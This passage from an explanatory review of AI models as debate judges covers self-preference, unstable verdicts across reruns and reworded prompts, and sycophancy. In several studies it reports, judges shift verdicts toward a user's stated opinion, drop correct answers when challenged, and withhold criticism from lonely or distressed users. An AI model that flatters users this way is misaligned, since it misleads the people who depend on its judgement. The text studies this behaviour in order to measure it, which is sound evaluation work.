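Naming specific models has less consistent effects. Ansari and colleagues found that showing the names slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places. This may be because a name like "GPT-5.6 Sol" is a less direct sign than "your own" that the judge wrote the text. *UDA* (2025) cites earlier research in which real names lowered self-preference in large models and raised it in small ones. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Grok 2, rating statements on contested political topics, showed a positive bias when the source was hidden and a negative one towards text attributed to Grok 2.

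The safest prompt for a debate judge gives the debaters neutral labels and never calls a speech "yours". If the model wrote one side's speeches in a chat, it should judge the debate in a new chat.

### Masking the author's style

Hiding names leaves the prose unchanged, and the judges in the medical study favoured their own answers without seeing names. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a model not involved in the contest, rewrite both answers in the same lively style. The rewriting reduced self-preference, measured against outside judges, from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. Some of the smaller model's 18.7 points may have come from random guessing, since this test lacked the control group that Roytburg and colleagues later introduced.

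Rewriting is riskier in a debate, where small changes of wording can change the argument. If "most plumbers need a van" becomes "plumbers need their vans", the opponent's reply about plumbers who cycle looks stronger. People would have to check that each rewritten speech made the same claims with the same qualifications. Rewriting also doesn't remove any opinion the judge shares with the model that wrote the speech.

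Simply warning the judge about self-preference seems to do little. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a reminder corrected none of Llama-3.1-8B's biased choices between news summaries. Steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it reads, corrected up to 97% of them. But it also overturned 47% to 93% (depending on the method) of the choices where the model had picked its own summary and outside judges agreed.

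A simpler precaution is to use a judge from a model family that is not debating, or a panel of judges from different families. This removes the direct conflict of interest, but an outside judge can still share one debater's style or opinions.

### Evidence from debates

None of these tests measured self-preference in debates on contested questions. Khan and colleagues found no clear sign that judges ranked debaters that shared their base model more highly, but those debates were about stories, with questions that had an answer key. Sternlicht and colleagues found that model judges rated GPT-4.1's speeches on controversial topics above those of human experts. The speeches may have been better, or the judges may favor text written by any language model. Radharapu and colleagues consider their debate results compatible with self-preference, but those results are rates of ties, not wins.

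Carro and colleagues came closest to the crossed design by having each pair of models swap stances, but their only judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was not one of the debaters. It favoured o3 over Claude Sonnet 4, also an Anthropic model, so any preference for Anthropic's models was too weak to reverse that result. It is impossible to tell whether the judge had such a preference without comparing it with other judges. Having o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and a model from a third developer judge the same transcripts would provide most of the missing comparison.

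## Changes of verdict between prompts and between runs

A judge from an outside model family can be fair to both debaters and still be unreliable. It might pick the advocate in the car ban debate on one run and the opponent on the next, or change its verdict because the prompt asks who was "more persuasive" instead of "more convincing". Researchers can detect either problem only by asking the judge again.

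### Which changes should matter

| What changes | Example | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The judge reads the same prompt again | No |
| Wording of the instruction | "More convincing" becomes "more persuasive" | No, if the meaning is the same |
| Output format | The judge gives its reasons before the verdict, not after it | No, although reasoning first may correct a mistake |
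| Point of view | A plumber's own account becomes a story about a plumber | Usually not, if every relevant fact survives |
| What to judge | "Who argued better?" becomes "Which policy is right?" | It may |

Point of view is the hardest case, because a judge could reasonably treat the same claim differently depending on who makes it. If a plumber writes "I can't work without my van", a reader may wonder whether he is exaggerating, but the claim looks like an established fact when a narrator writes "The plumber can't work without his van".

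### Flip rate and entropy

Researchers calculate the flip rate for repeated runs in different ways. Suppose a judge reads one transcript ten times and picks the advocate eight times. The flip rate is 20% if it means the share of runs that differ from the judge's usual verdict, but 36% if it means the share of pairs of runs that disagree (16 of 45).

The entropy that Carro and colleagues used for repeated answers has a maximum that depends on the number of options. Dividing by that maximum gives a scale from 0 (always the same verdict) to 1 (all K possible verdicts equally common):

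NE = −(1/ln K) Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of runs that return verdict k. The 8–2 split has a normalised entropy of 0.72 if the judge had two verdicts to choose from, but 0.31 if it had five. Studies can therefore be compared on this measure only if their judges had the same number of verdicts to choose from.

Much of the variation between runs comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most probable word, but verdicts can still vary. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 general prompts, ten times each, at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 prompts. On the other ten, 32.2% of pairs of runs disagreed, or 6.4% across all 50. The same model won overall in every run.

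The average flip rate can hide large differences between questions. Among the 12 questions that *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists for GPT-4o-mini, the flip rate was 0% to 4% on the three knowledge questions and 28% to 46% on the three coding questions.

### Repeatable on one prompt, reversed on another

A judge can give the same verdict every time it runs a prompt and still reverse that verdict when the prompt is reworded. Suppose a model gives the advocate a 52% probability when asked who was more convincing, but 48% when asked who was more persuasive. If it always picks the likelier answer, it will name the advocate on every run of the first prompt and the opponent on every run of the second, even though the entropy of its verdicts is zero for each prompt. If it sampled in proportion to those probabilities instead, its verdicts would vary more between runs, but rewording would barely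 change how often it named each side.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, found real cases close to this. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two versions of the instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated the identical prompt. The cost of rewording is then

agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical prompts

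Llama 3 8B rated 250 summaries for coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave the same score every time it was given the same prompt, but when the prompt's wording changed, it gave a different score to 33.2% of the summaries.

Among judges consistent enough across repeated runs to compare, rewording the prompt reduced a judge's agreement with itself by an average of 18.1 percentage points for coherence, 5.7 for factual statements, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, only the coherence and factual results clearly exceeded the researchers' threshold of 2 points. Recent models were also affected. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with itself on coherence in 91.6% of repeats and 73.6% of rewordings.

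Coherence was the only task scored on a five-point scale, where even a move from 3 to 4 counts as a change, but it still had the largest effect when the researchers reduced the scale to two values. Pointwise judging of debates, which scores each side separately, may be affected in the same way, although a wording that lowers both sides' scores equally wouldn't change the winner.

All such tests depend on the two instructions meaning the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues had no independent check that their pairs did. The two prompts in *The Coin Flip Judge?* differ more, since one lists criteria such as correctness and completeness, while the other lists none and instructs the judge to think step by step. A judge may change its verdict between those prompts because the instructions differ.

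### Moral dilemmas told in different ways

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models each judge 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. These questions have no answer key. The models ran at a temperature of 0.4 and could decide that the narrator was at fault, the other party was, everyone was, no one was, or the post gave too little information.

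Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not one of the judges, wrote 11 altered versions of each post:

- Three had surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant sentence such as a remark about the weather.
- Six had persuasive additions, three meant to increase the narrator's blame and three meant to reduce it.
- Two changed the point of view, either to a first-person account without the forum's slang or to a third-person story about "the main person".

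Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. The researchers then compared the verdict on each altered post with the most common verdict in three runs on the original. They also tested changes to the prompt on a separate sample of texts.

| Judge | Three runs of the original disagree | Surface edits | Persuasive additions | Point of view | Reasons before verdict | Instructions moved to system prompt |
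|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 21.0% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 27.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 30.0% | 21.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

The two columns measure different things, which weakens Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's conclusion that surface edits cause no more flips than the models' own inconsistency. Three runs have more chances to disagree with each other than a single run has to depart from the usual verdict. If a judge's verdicts vary between two options, repetition alone should produce a flip rate between a third and two thirds of the figure in the first column. For GPT-4.1, that is 1.3% to 2.6%, well below the 7.3% for surface edits. The rates for Claude and Qwen also exceed their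 ranges, and only DeepSeek's falls within its range. Some of these flips may be justified, since one edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image.

Some of the persuasive additions may fairly change a verdict, such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way," which is evidence about the narrator. A report that most people thought the narrator had overreacted raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Declarations of innocence backfired, raising it by 1.9 points. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him.

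Changing the point of view had the largest effect of the three kinds of edit. It flipped 21.3% of verdicts in the first-person version and 27.3% in the third-person version, an average of 24.3%. However, the researchers also tailored the judge's prompt to each version. Their third-person prompts, for example, use labels such as "Main_At_Fault" in place of the forum's abbreviations. The average therefore combines the effects of a new narrator, a less recognisable kind of text and new labels.

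### The structure of the prompt

In the tests in the last two columns of the table, the dilemma stayed the same, but the judge either gave its explanation before its verdict or received its instructions in the system prompt, a separate message that sets out the model's task. Neither adds any moral evidence, but each changed more than a fifth of verdicts.

The researchers conclude that the structure of the prompt matters more than any other factor they tested. This comparison is less secure because the tests of prompt structure used 1,200 texts drawn equally from GPT-4.1's four main verdicts. In the full set, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were by far the most stable. They make up only a quarter of the smaller sample, so it should produce more flips whatever the researchers change.

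In another test, the judge received the dilemma without any instruction to judge it, and GPT-4.1-mini sorted the free-form replies into the five verdicts. The flip rate was 55%. Much of this could be sorting error, since GPT-4.1-mini matched one human annotator on 47.5% of a small sample and the other on 55.9%. It was far more reliable at classifying whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. There is also little reason to expect a model to give the same verdict when it isn't asked for one.

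Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed their verdicts, with an overall flip rate of 19.4% on the same 1,200 texts.

### Prompting strategies and accuracy

Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026), in *ProMoral-Bench*, compared ten ways of prompting for moral judgements, using datasets in which people had already labelled each case. One contains short scenarios to mark as acceptable or unacceptable, and another contains longer Reddit dilemmas with five possible verdicts. The researchers then altered some of the most accurate prompts:

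| Judge and task | Change to the prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, short scenarios | Adds the role of a "typical reasonable adult" | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1, short scenarios | Shows worked examples of unacceptable behaviour only | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Reddit dilemmas | Shows examples of only two of the five verdicts | 65.6% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Reddit dilemmas | Reasons from self-direction, not conformity | 63.0% | 60.7% |
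| Claude Sonnet 4, Reddit dilemmas | Weighs several moral frameworks, with the same change of value | 60.7% | 54.1% |

The largest drop came from changing which values the judge was told to hold, which may be a legitimate reason for a verdict to change. A judge told to value self-direction should sometimes disagree with one told to value conformity.

Many more verdicts may have changed than these small drops in accuracy indicate. If a new prompt corrects 5% of verdicts and makes another 6% wrong, accuracy falls by one percentage point although 11% of the verdicts have changed. The researchers also ran each prompt only once per case, so they can't separate the effect of a new prompt from ordinary variation between runs.

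A judge should also notice a small change when it matters, and the same paper tests this with 200 pairs of original and edited scenarios. In one original, someone puts shampoo in a woman's coffee, and in the edited version it is sugar. Changing the phrase that told GPT-4.1 to think step by step widened the gap in accuracy between original and edited scenarios from 2 percentage points to 4. But that is only two more correct answers out of 200 on the originals and two fewer on the edited versions, which could easily be chance.

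The choice of prompting strategy affected accuracy much more on the disputed Reddit dilemmas than on the short scenarios. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro five worked examples with reasons, instead of only an instruction to think step by step, raised its accuracy on the dilemmas from 31.7% to 60.0%. On the short scenarios, its accuracy fell slightly, from 92.2% to 91.5%. Disagreement about the dilemmas may explain part of this difference, but the examples also showed the model how the Reddit dataset uses its five labels.

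### Rewording the judge's prompt on debate transcripts

The closest tests on debates found smaller effects. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used programming problems with an answer key and two Qwen3.5 models as judges. The researchers replaced a prompt that urged the judge to be sceptical with a simpler one. On debates, the judges' accuracy scores changed by at most 0.014 on a 0-to-1 scale, but in consultancy the smaller judge became noticeably more accurate. Perhaps the opponent in a debate already provides the scepticism that the original prompt asked for. Individual verdicts could still have flipped in both directions and left the averages stable.

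In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user questioned or argued with an assistant for five turns on contested topics such as abortion and a wealth tax. The judge, Qwen3.5-397B, then classified the assistant's final position. When the researchers changed the output format and told the judge to give its evidence and reasons before its verdict, it returned the same verdict on 92% of 300 conversations. When they reran whole conversations with identical settings, the verdicts matched in only 79.1% of cases. Generating a new debate may therefore change the verdict more often than a modest change to the judge's prompt does.

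Neither experiment asked a judge to name the winner of a debate on a question with no answer key. Classifying a position is probably easier than deciding who argued better, so verdicts on winners could change more often.

### Whether instability is proper uncertainty

Some instability may be appropriate, since a judge that has to name one side can reflect a split among readers only by varying its verdict. If so, verdicts should change most often on questions that divide people. Changes between two equivalent prompts should also go in each direction about equally often, since the difference in wording gives no reason to favour either side.

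Some evidence suggests that verdicts flip more often on hard questions. In the Reddit study, verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped most often, although the paper is inconsistent about how often, giving both 30.2% and 54.0% as the overall flip rate for verdicts that blamed no one. Models that were less consistent on the original post also flipped more when it changed. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 in the paper's results, but its abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71.

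But these tests identify hard questions using the models' own answers rather than human votes. *Pinned and Still Unstable* likewise counts a comparison as close when the judge changes its verdict, so its results can't show that judges change their verdicts mainly on close comparisons.

The correlation with entropy also has a simpler explanation, which is that high-entropy verdicts would often change between runs even if the prompt stayed the same. At a normalised entropy of 0.4, van Nuenen and Sachdeva's fitted curves predict that 35% to 55% of verdicts will flip. With five possible verdicts, that entropy corresponds to a split of about 65–35 between two of them, and two runs of an unchanged prompt would disagree about 45% of the time, so the alterations seem to add little. At an entropy of 0.05, the curves predict 15% to 25%, while repetition alone would produce about 3%. These rough estimates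 suggest that many of the flips beyond those expected from repetition occur on dilemmas where the judge had seemed sure of its answer.

Of the four judges, GPT-4.1 was the most consistent when the same prompt was run again, yet its verdicts changed most often when its instructions were moved to the system prompt. Rewording the prompt also changed verdicts on the factual statements in *JudgeSense*, even though an answer key marks each one true or false.

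The direction of the flips is even harder to explain as uncertainty. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated the original prompt, the flips split almost evenly, with 15 going from clearing the narrator to blaming them and 20 going the other way. When they changed the structure of the prompt, 395 flips went towards blame and 1,715 went away from it. Many of these came from the test with no instructions, but excluding that test still leaves 295 towards blame and 940 away from it. About half of the texts had been chosen because GPT-4.1 blamed the narrator, so the imbalance is unlikely to come from a shortage of dilemmas that could move towards blame.

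The evidence is weaker for changes in point of view. When the point of view changed, 1,852 verdicts flipped towards blaming the narrator and 1,254 flipped away from it, but most of the original verdicts had cleared the narrator and could flip only towards blame. If about 60% of the original verdicts had cleared the narrator, flips were equally likely in both directions for any given verdict that could make them.

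Repeating one prompt won't reveal whether its wording favours one side, because a judge can be as consistent between runs as Llama 3 8B was and still change its verdict when the wording changes. A city that wanted a verdict on its car ban debate would need several equivalent prompts, with several runs of each, and should publish how the verdicts split. It should also choose the prompts before seeing any results, because in a close debate, someone who has seen them may be able to decide the winner by choosing the prompt.

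## Verdicts that follow an opinion the judge has been told

Someone asking for a verdict on the car ban debate can change it without editing the instructions, by mentioning which side they support. A judge is sycophantic if learning someone's opinion, usually the user's, moves its verdict towards that opinion by more than the information justifies. Debaters may also adapt to their audience, as they did when Carro and colleagues described a judge to them, but this section is about judges adapting.

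A judge can learn what the user thinks or wants in several ways, and they don't all give it the same reason to move:

| Situation | Example | What could fairly change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The user states a view | "I support the ban. Who won?" | The opinion itself, slightly, if it is evidence |
| A debater is the user | "I'm Debater B. Who won?" | Nothing |
| The narrator of a dispute is the user | "My neighbour's van blocks my drive, so I reported him" | Doubt about whether the account is complete |
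| The user objects afterwards | "Are you sure? I think B won" | A new argument, or a mistake the user has spotted |

### How far an opinion should move a judge

Bayes' rule gives the size of a reasonable change. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely people are to express the opinion if it is true as if it is false. Suppose a judge gives each side of the car ban debate a 50% chance of having argued better, so the odds are 1. The user then says that the ban's advocate argued better. If that opinion is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the odds become 1.2 and the probability rises to 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. A judge that moves to 80% has odds of 4, so it has treated the user as four times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false.

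*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2025) uses this reasoning to separate sycophancy from sensible updating. Six models estimated how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, or whether a culture would accept it. Each model gave one estimate with no opinion given, another after reading that a named person believed in one outcome, and a third after the user stated the same belief as "I believe". If the user knows no more than the named person, any extra shift in response to the user's belief is sycophancy.

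The researchers report average changes in log odds across the three tasks. The table converts them (assuming natural logarithms) into the effect on a judge that starts at 50%.

| Model | After a third party's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |

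The two Llama models' verdicts shifted toward an opinion when it was the user's but hardly at all when it was a third party's, which is hard to defend. Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift occurred regardless of whose opinion it was. That could be reasonable updating, but Atwell and colleagues point out that users who quote only one person's opinion may seem to share it, so some of that shift may also be sycophancy.

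Their other measure tests whether a model's probability estimates are consistent. The model states how likely an outcome is, and how likely some new evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate it should reach after seeing the evidence. For example, a model that starts at 50% and thinks the evidence is twice as likely if the outcome is true as if it is false should move to 67%. If it moves only to 60%, and the user's agreement then pushes it to 70%, its error shrinks from 7 points to 3. The researchers repeatedly found this pattern when models had underreacted to evidence, and they describe such improvements as right for the wrong reason.

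A weakness of this measure is that the 67% leaves out the user's opinion, which amounts to giving that opinion a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. This conflicts with the researchers' own premise that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence.

Training Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent estimates almost removed the difference between the influence of the user's opinion and that of a third party's, mainly because the third party's opinion became far more influential. If the trained model's estimate started at 50%, a third party's opinion would move it to 66% and the user's would move it to 68%. A city that used the trained model as a judge would have to hide everyone's opinions from it, not just the user's.

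### Whether an opinion about values is evidence

A user's opinion can have a likelihood ratio above 1 only if there is something for her to be right about. If the question is how a car ban would affect traffic, a transport engineer's opinion is good evidence. If the question is who argued better, the judge can give a little weight to the view of a user who has read the transcript, as a second reader. But her view of cars is not evidence about the quality of the speeches.

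An opinion's value as evidence is harder to assess when the question is whether the ban is right. If the question has a correct answer and people are slightly better than chance at finding it, each opinion is some evidence. If it has no correct answer, the judge can learn what the user values from her opinion, but not which policy is right. Even if there is a correct answer, one opinion is weak evidence when people are divided. On a question that splits them 55–45, at most 55% can be right, so the opinion of a person picked at random has a likelihood ratio of at most 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2. A judge that already knows which side has the majority learns even less, because it already knew that many people held the user's view.

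A user who is better informed than most people can give what he knows as a reason, and the judge can weigh that reason whichever side the user supports. A plumber, for example, can explain how losing his van would affect him. Large shifts in the verdict in response to an opinion given without reasons are therefore suspect on any evenly divided question, whatever one thinks about moral truth.

### Objections after the verdict

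In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) compared how models respond to a user's objections with how they do in ordinary pairwise judging. They took 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice tests, on subjects such as medicine and logic, and had eight models answer them and give reasons. For each model, they chose questions on which another model disagreed, aiming for the first model to be right about half the time.

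The model then saw the rival answer and the full reasoning behind it, either in the user's next message or alongside its own answer in a single prompt with instructions to choose the more accurate one. The table shows how often the model adopted the rival answer.

| Model | All questions: user's message | All questions: side by side | Model was right: user's message | Model was right: side by side |
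|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |

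Seven of the eight models abandoned their answers more often when the challenge came from the user than when they compared the two answers side by side, although DeepSeek-V3's difference could be chance. GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. The effect was largest in the Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B abandoned 80.3% of its correct answers when the user challenged it and 43.4% in the side-by-side comparison.

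This comparison shows that the same two arguments can get different verdicts in a chat and in a judging prompt, but it doesn't isolate deference to the user. The message began by asking the model to assess "the following reasoning" and never stated that the user agreed with it. The rival answer also came last in the conversation, which may have helped it.

Shorter messages sounded more like a user's own opinion. "Are you sure?", followed by the rival answer introduced with "I think", changed 53.8% of answers on average, almost as many as the full reasoning did (56.1%). The blunter "The answer should be C" changed 84.5%, while a formal request to assess the answer without any reasoning changed 24.1%. Models may have partly been obeying the blunter message, since they could take it as a correction from someone who has the answer key.

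Giving way to an objection is useful when the first answer was wrong. After the blunt message, the models dropped 92.9% of their wrong answers and 75.7% of their right ones, a difference of 17.1 points after allowing for rounding. Side-by-side judging produced the largest difference, 24.6 points, although it changed far fewer answers. Kim and Khashabi therefore advise users who want to correct a model to start a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation. Even without an answer key, researchers could check whether the same objection to a verdict on the car ban has more influence in a chat than in side-by-side judging.

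### Users who keep arguing

When a user argues at length, it is harder to tell whether a judge that agrees is being sycophantic, because a judge should respond to good arguments. Nogueira and colleagues therefore gave every topic to three simulated users. One was undecided, one agreed with a claim such as "Abortion should be decriminalized in Brazil", and one disagreed. An assistant that endorsed the claim with all three had a fixed opinion. If it endorsed the claim with the user who agreed and rejected it with the user who disagreed, the researchers classed it as sycophantic on that topic.

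One study tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. The median rate of sycophancy was 50.0% when users pressed the assistant for its opinion and 78.9% when they argued their own side without asking for one. According to the paper's abstract, arguing made sycophancy two to three times as common, but the ratio of these medians is about 1.6.

The assistants differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro was sycophantic on 21.1% of topics when asked for an opinion and on 86.8% when users argued. Kimi K2's rate fell from 31.6% to 23.7% when users argued, and Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed below 8% in both settings. Claude Opus 4.6 kept a fixed or nearly fixed opinion on 55.3% of topics in both settings. The researchers conclude that training, not something unavoidable in language models, determines how easily an assistant gives way. The differences fit that explanation, but the study didn't test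 it by varying any model's training.

These rates probably overstate sycophancy, because the users gave reasons and no opponent replied. An assistant without firm views could be persuaded by a one-sided case for abortion and then by an equally one-sided case against it, whatever either user believed. A further test suggests that the arguments did matter. When assistants already had an opinion, Claude Opus 4.6 playing the user overturned it in 71.0% of conversations, while a smaller model, Sabiazinho-4, did so in 58.6%. Deference alone wouldn't explain that gap, since both users declared the same position. But the smaller model still overturned most of the opinions it attacked, and we can't tell how many of those changes its arguments justified. Having a third party make the same arguments while the user stays neutral would help to separate the effect of the arguments from deference to the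 user.

Assistants also agreed with users more as conversations went on. In a sample that the researchers judged turn by turn, the share of assistants' positions that matched the user's rose from 22% to 71% when users asked for an opinion, and from 41% to 78% when they argued. The researchers describe the effect of argument as instant, but about half of the final 78% developed after the first turn. A debate judge that discusses its verdict at length with a supporter of the losing side may be swayed in the same way.

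### When the user is one of the parties

When a user took part in a dispute, the judge can infer which verdict they would like even if they state no opinion. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) has the cleanest design for testing this. Each of its 60 disputes appears in four versions, which vary which party is called "me" and whose story comes first but keep all other wording the same.

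Swapping the user's side separates a judge's bias toward the user from its preference for one position, much as having each model argue both stances isolates self-preference. Suppose the ban's advocate wins 90% of verdicts when the user is the advocate and 60% when the user is the opponent. The advocate averages 75%, which reflects the merits of the case or the judge's own opinion. The user wins 90% as advocate and 40% as opponent, an average of 65%. A judge unaffected by the user's side would give the user an average of 50%, so the bias toward the user adds 15 points.

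In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton ran a similar test on arguments between Wikipedia editors. Every conversation ended with one personal attack. The researchers replaced one editor's username with "Me" and asked whose behaviour was more problematic. With the original usernames, four models blamed the attacker in 66.7% of cases on average. This fell to 58.5% when the attacker was labelled "Me" and rose to 70.5% when another editor was. When the attack itself was removed from the transcript, the models blamed the attacker in 48.2% of cases with the original usernames, 38.3% when the attacker was "Me" and 54.8% when another editor was "Me", so the label mattered more when the models had less evidence.

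Two models account for most of the effect. With the attack visible, calling the attacker "Me" reduced blame from 62.4% to 42.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.4% to 45.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The change was about 3 points for Mistral 7B and 2 for GPT-4.1-mini. The models' answers about whether an attack had happened hardly changed in any condition, which suggests that the bias entered when the models assigned responsibility.

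Farzi and colleagues interpret this as favouring the narrator, in a way closely related to sycophancy. However, "Me" was also one of the answers the judge could give, and a model that answers "Me" could seem to be blaming itself. Some models may have avoided the word, as GPT-3.5 avoided the label 1 in favour of −1. Keeping both usernames and adding a line such as "I am the second editor" would test this.

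### Lonely and distressed users

Information about how a user feels can also make a model less critical. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. In one condition, the prompt asked the model to comment on "the narrator's actions". In the other, the post appeared as the user's own message, with no instruction. GPT-4.1 then classified whether each reply implied that the narrator had done wrong.

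When the models addressed the user, they withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama-3.3-70B) of the critical judgements they had made about the narrator. Changes in the opposite direction were rare. But only the version about a narrator included a request for an evaluation. A model that responds to a sad story with sympathy when nobody has asked who was right hasn't necessarily changed its verdict. The classification also had no category for replies without a verdict.

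The effect of emotion is easier to interpret, because none of the replies to users had that instruction. The researchers added a note to the system prompt saying that the user had recently been feeling, for example, lonely. On average, this raised the share of withheld criticism by 12.9 percentage points for loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest increases, from 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion. Since even joy had an effect, much of the increase may come from mentioning any feeling, with loneliness adding about 5 points more than joy.

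On posts from another forum, for unpopular opinions, the models often stopped taking a position instead of moving to the user's side. When GPT-4o was told that the user had been angry, the share of its disagreements that changed to no stance rose by 63.2 percentage points. In a debate, the equivalent would be a judge calling a clear defeat a tie because the loser seemed upset. The judge could reasonably deliver the verdict more gently, but a debater's feelings have no bearing on whether she answered her opponent's arguments.

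### Describing the dispute as someone else's

One remedy is to hide which party is the user. The prompt can call the parties Debater A and Debater B, or describe them as two neighbours, so that the judge has no user to favour. This removes the cue that the label "Me" gave in the Wikipedia study, and the Reddit results suggest that models criticise a narrator more freely than a user.

Asking about a narrator instead of the user doesn't produce a neutral standard, though. When Li and colleagues did this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found fault in 94% of the posts and Qwen-2.5-7B in 58% of the same posts. At least one of them must be too harsh or too lenient, even with no user to flatter.

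Mentioning a speaker other than the user can also change a verdict. Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *From Fact to Judgment*, took 790 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether people really landed on the moon. They asked models either whether a statement answering the question was correct or whether a speaker who had given that answer in a short dialogue was correct. In the table, which shows four of their five models, every wrong answer about a false claim counts as approval of it.

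| Model | Approves true claims: statement / speaker | Approves false claims: statement / speaker | Average accuracy: statement / speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.2% / 75.1% | 19.7% / 32.7% | 70.2% / 71.2% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6% / 75.4% | 9.6% / 21.5% | 73.5% / 77.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% / 84.4% | 24.1% / 35.6% | 74.8% / 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% / 25.7% | 16.5% / 14.5% | 57.4% / 55.6% |

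The first three models agreed more readily with speakers than with bare statements, which Rabbani and colleagues call sycophantic, while Llama 3.1 8B was more critical of speakers. The term is doubtful for Mistral Small 3, because half of the claims were true and its approval rate rose from about 33% to about 48% while its overall accuracy improved. It seems to have rejected too many of the bare statements. Still, asking a model "Is Debater A right?" may produce a different verdict from asking whether A's claim is right, and the direction of the difference depends on the model.

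A third-party description also does not protect a verdict from later objections. When a model answered correctly, Rabbani and colleagues told it that its answer was incorrect, without giving a reason. Accuracy fell substantially in both versions of the task, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on true statements fell to 0.1%.

Changing "I" to "the narrator" leaves a harder problem, which is that the user chose which facts to include. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models as legal advisers, reports that models often base their analysis on a client's version of events and then use sound legal knowledge to support it. If a resident complains about her neighbour's van but leaves out that she had agreed to let him park it, the judge will not know about the agreement, even if it thinks she is someone other than the user. The best remedy is the other party's account, which a debate supplies by design.

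Asking the judge for its reasons may not reveal that its verdict followed the user's opinion. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) describes explanations of subjective dilemmas that list the chosen option's advantages and ignore the other's. Such an explanation can look like careful reasoning even when the user's preference settled the answer. Asking again with the user's stated opinion reversed is a better check, because a judge that was following the user will change its verdict.

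On some questions, hiding which person is the user removes information the judge needs. If two friends argue over whether to visit Alaska or Bali but only one of them is going, a judge that reads about "Person A" and "Person B" can't tell whose preference should count.

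## Political and moral leanings in verdicts

A leaning is a consistent direction in a judge's verdicts across many political or moral issues. A judge that gives most debates on the car ban to the side in favour may only have a stance on cars, but if it also favours the left-wing side in debates on rent control, gun laws and the death penalty, it may have a leaning. A judge can have strong stances without a leaning, for example if it favours the left on half of the issues and the right on the other half.

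Over n issues, a political leaning to the left can be written as

leaning = (1/n) Σ (Jᵢ − Rᵢ)

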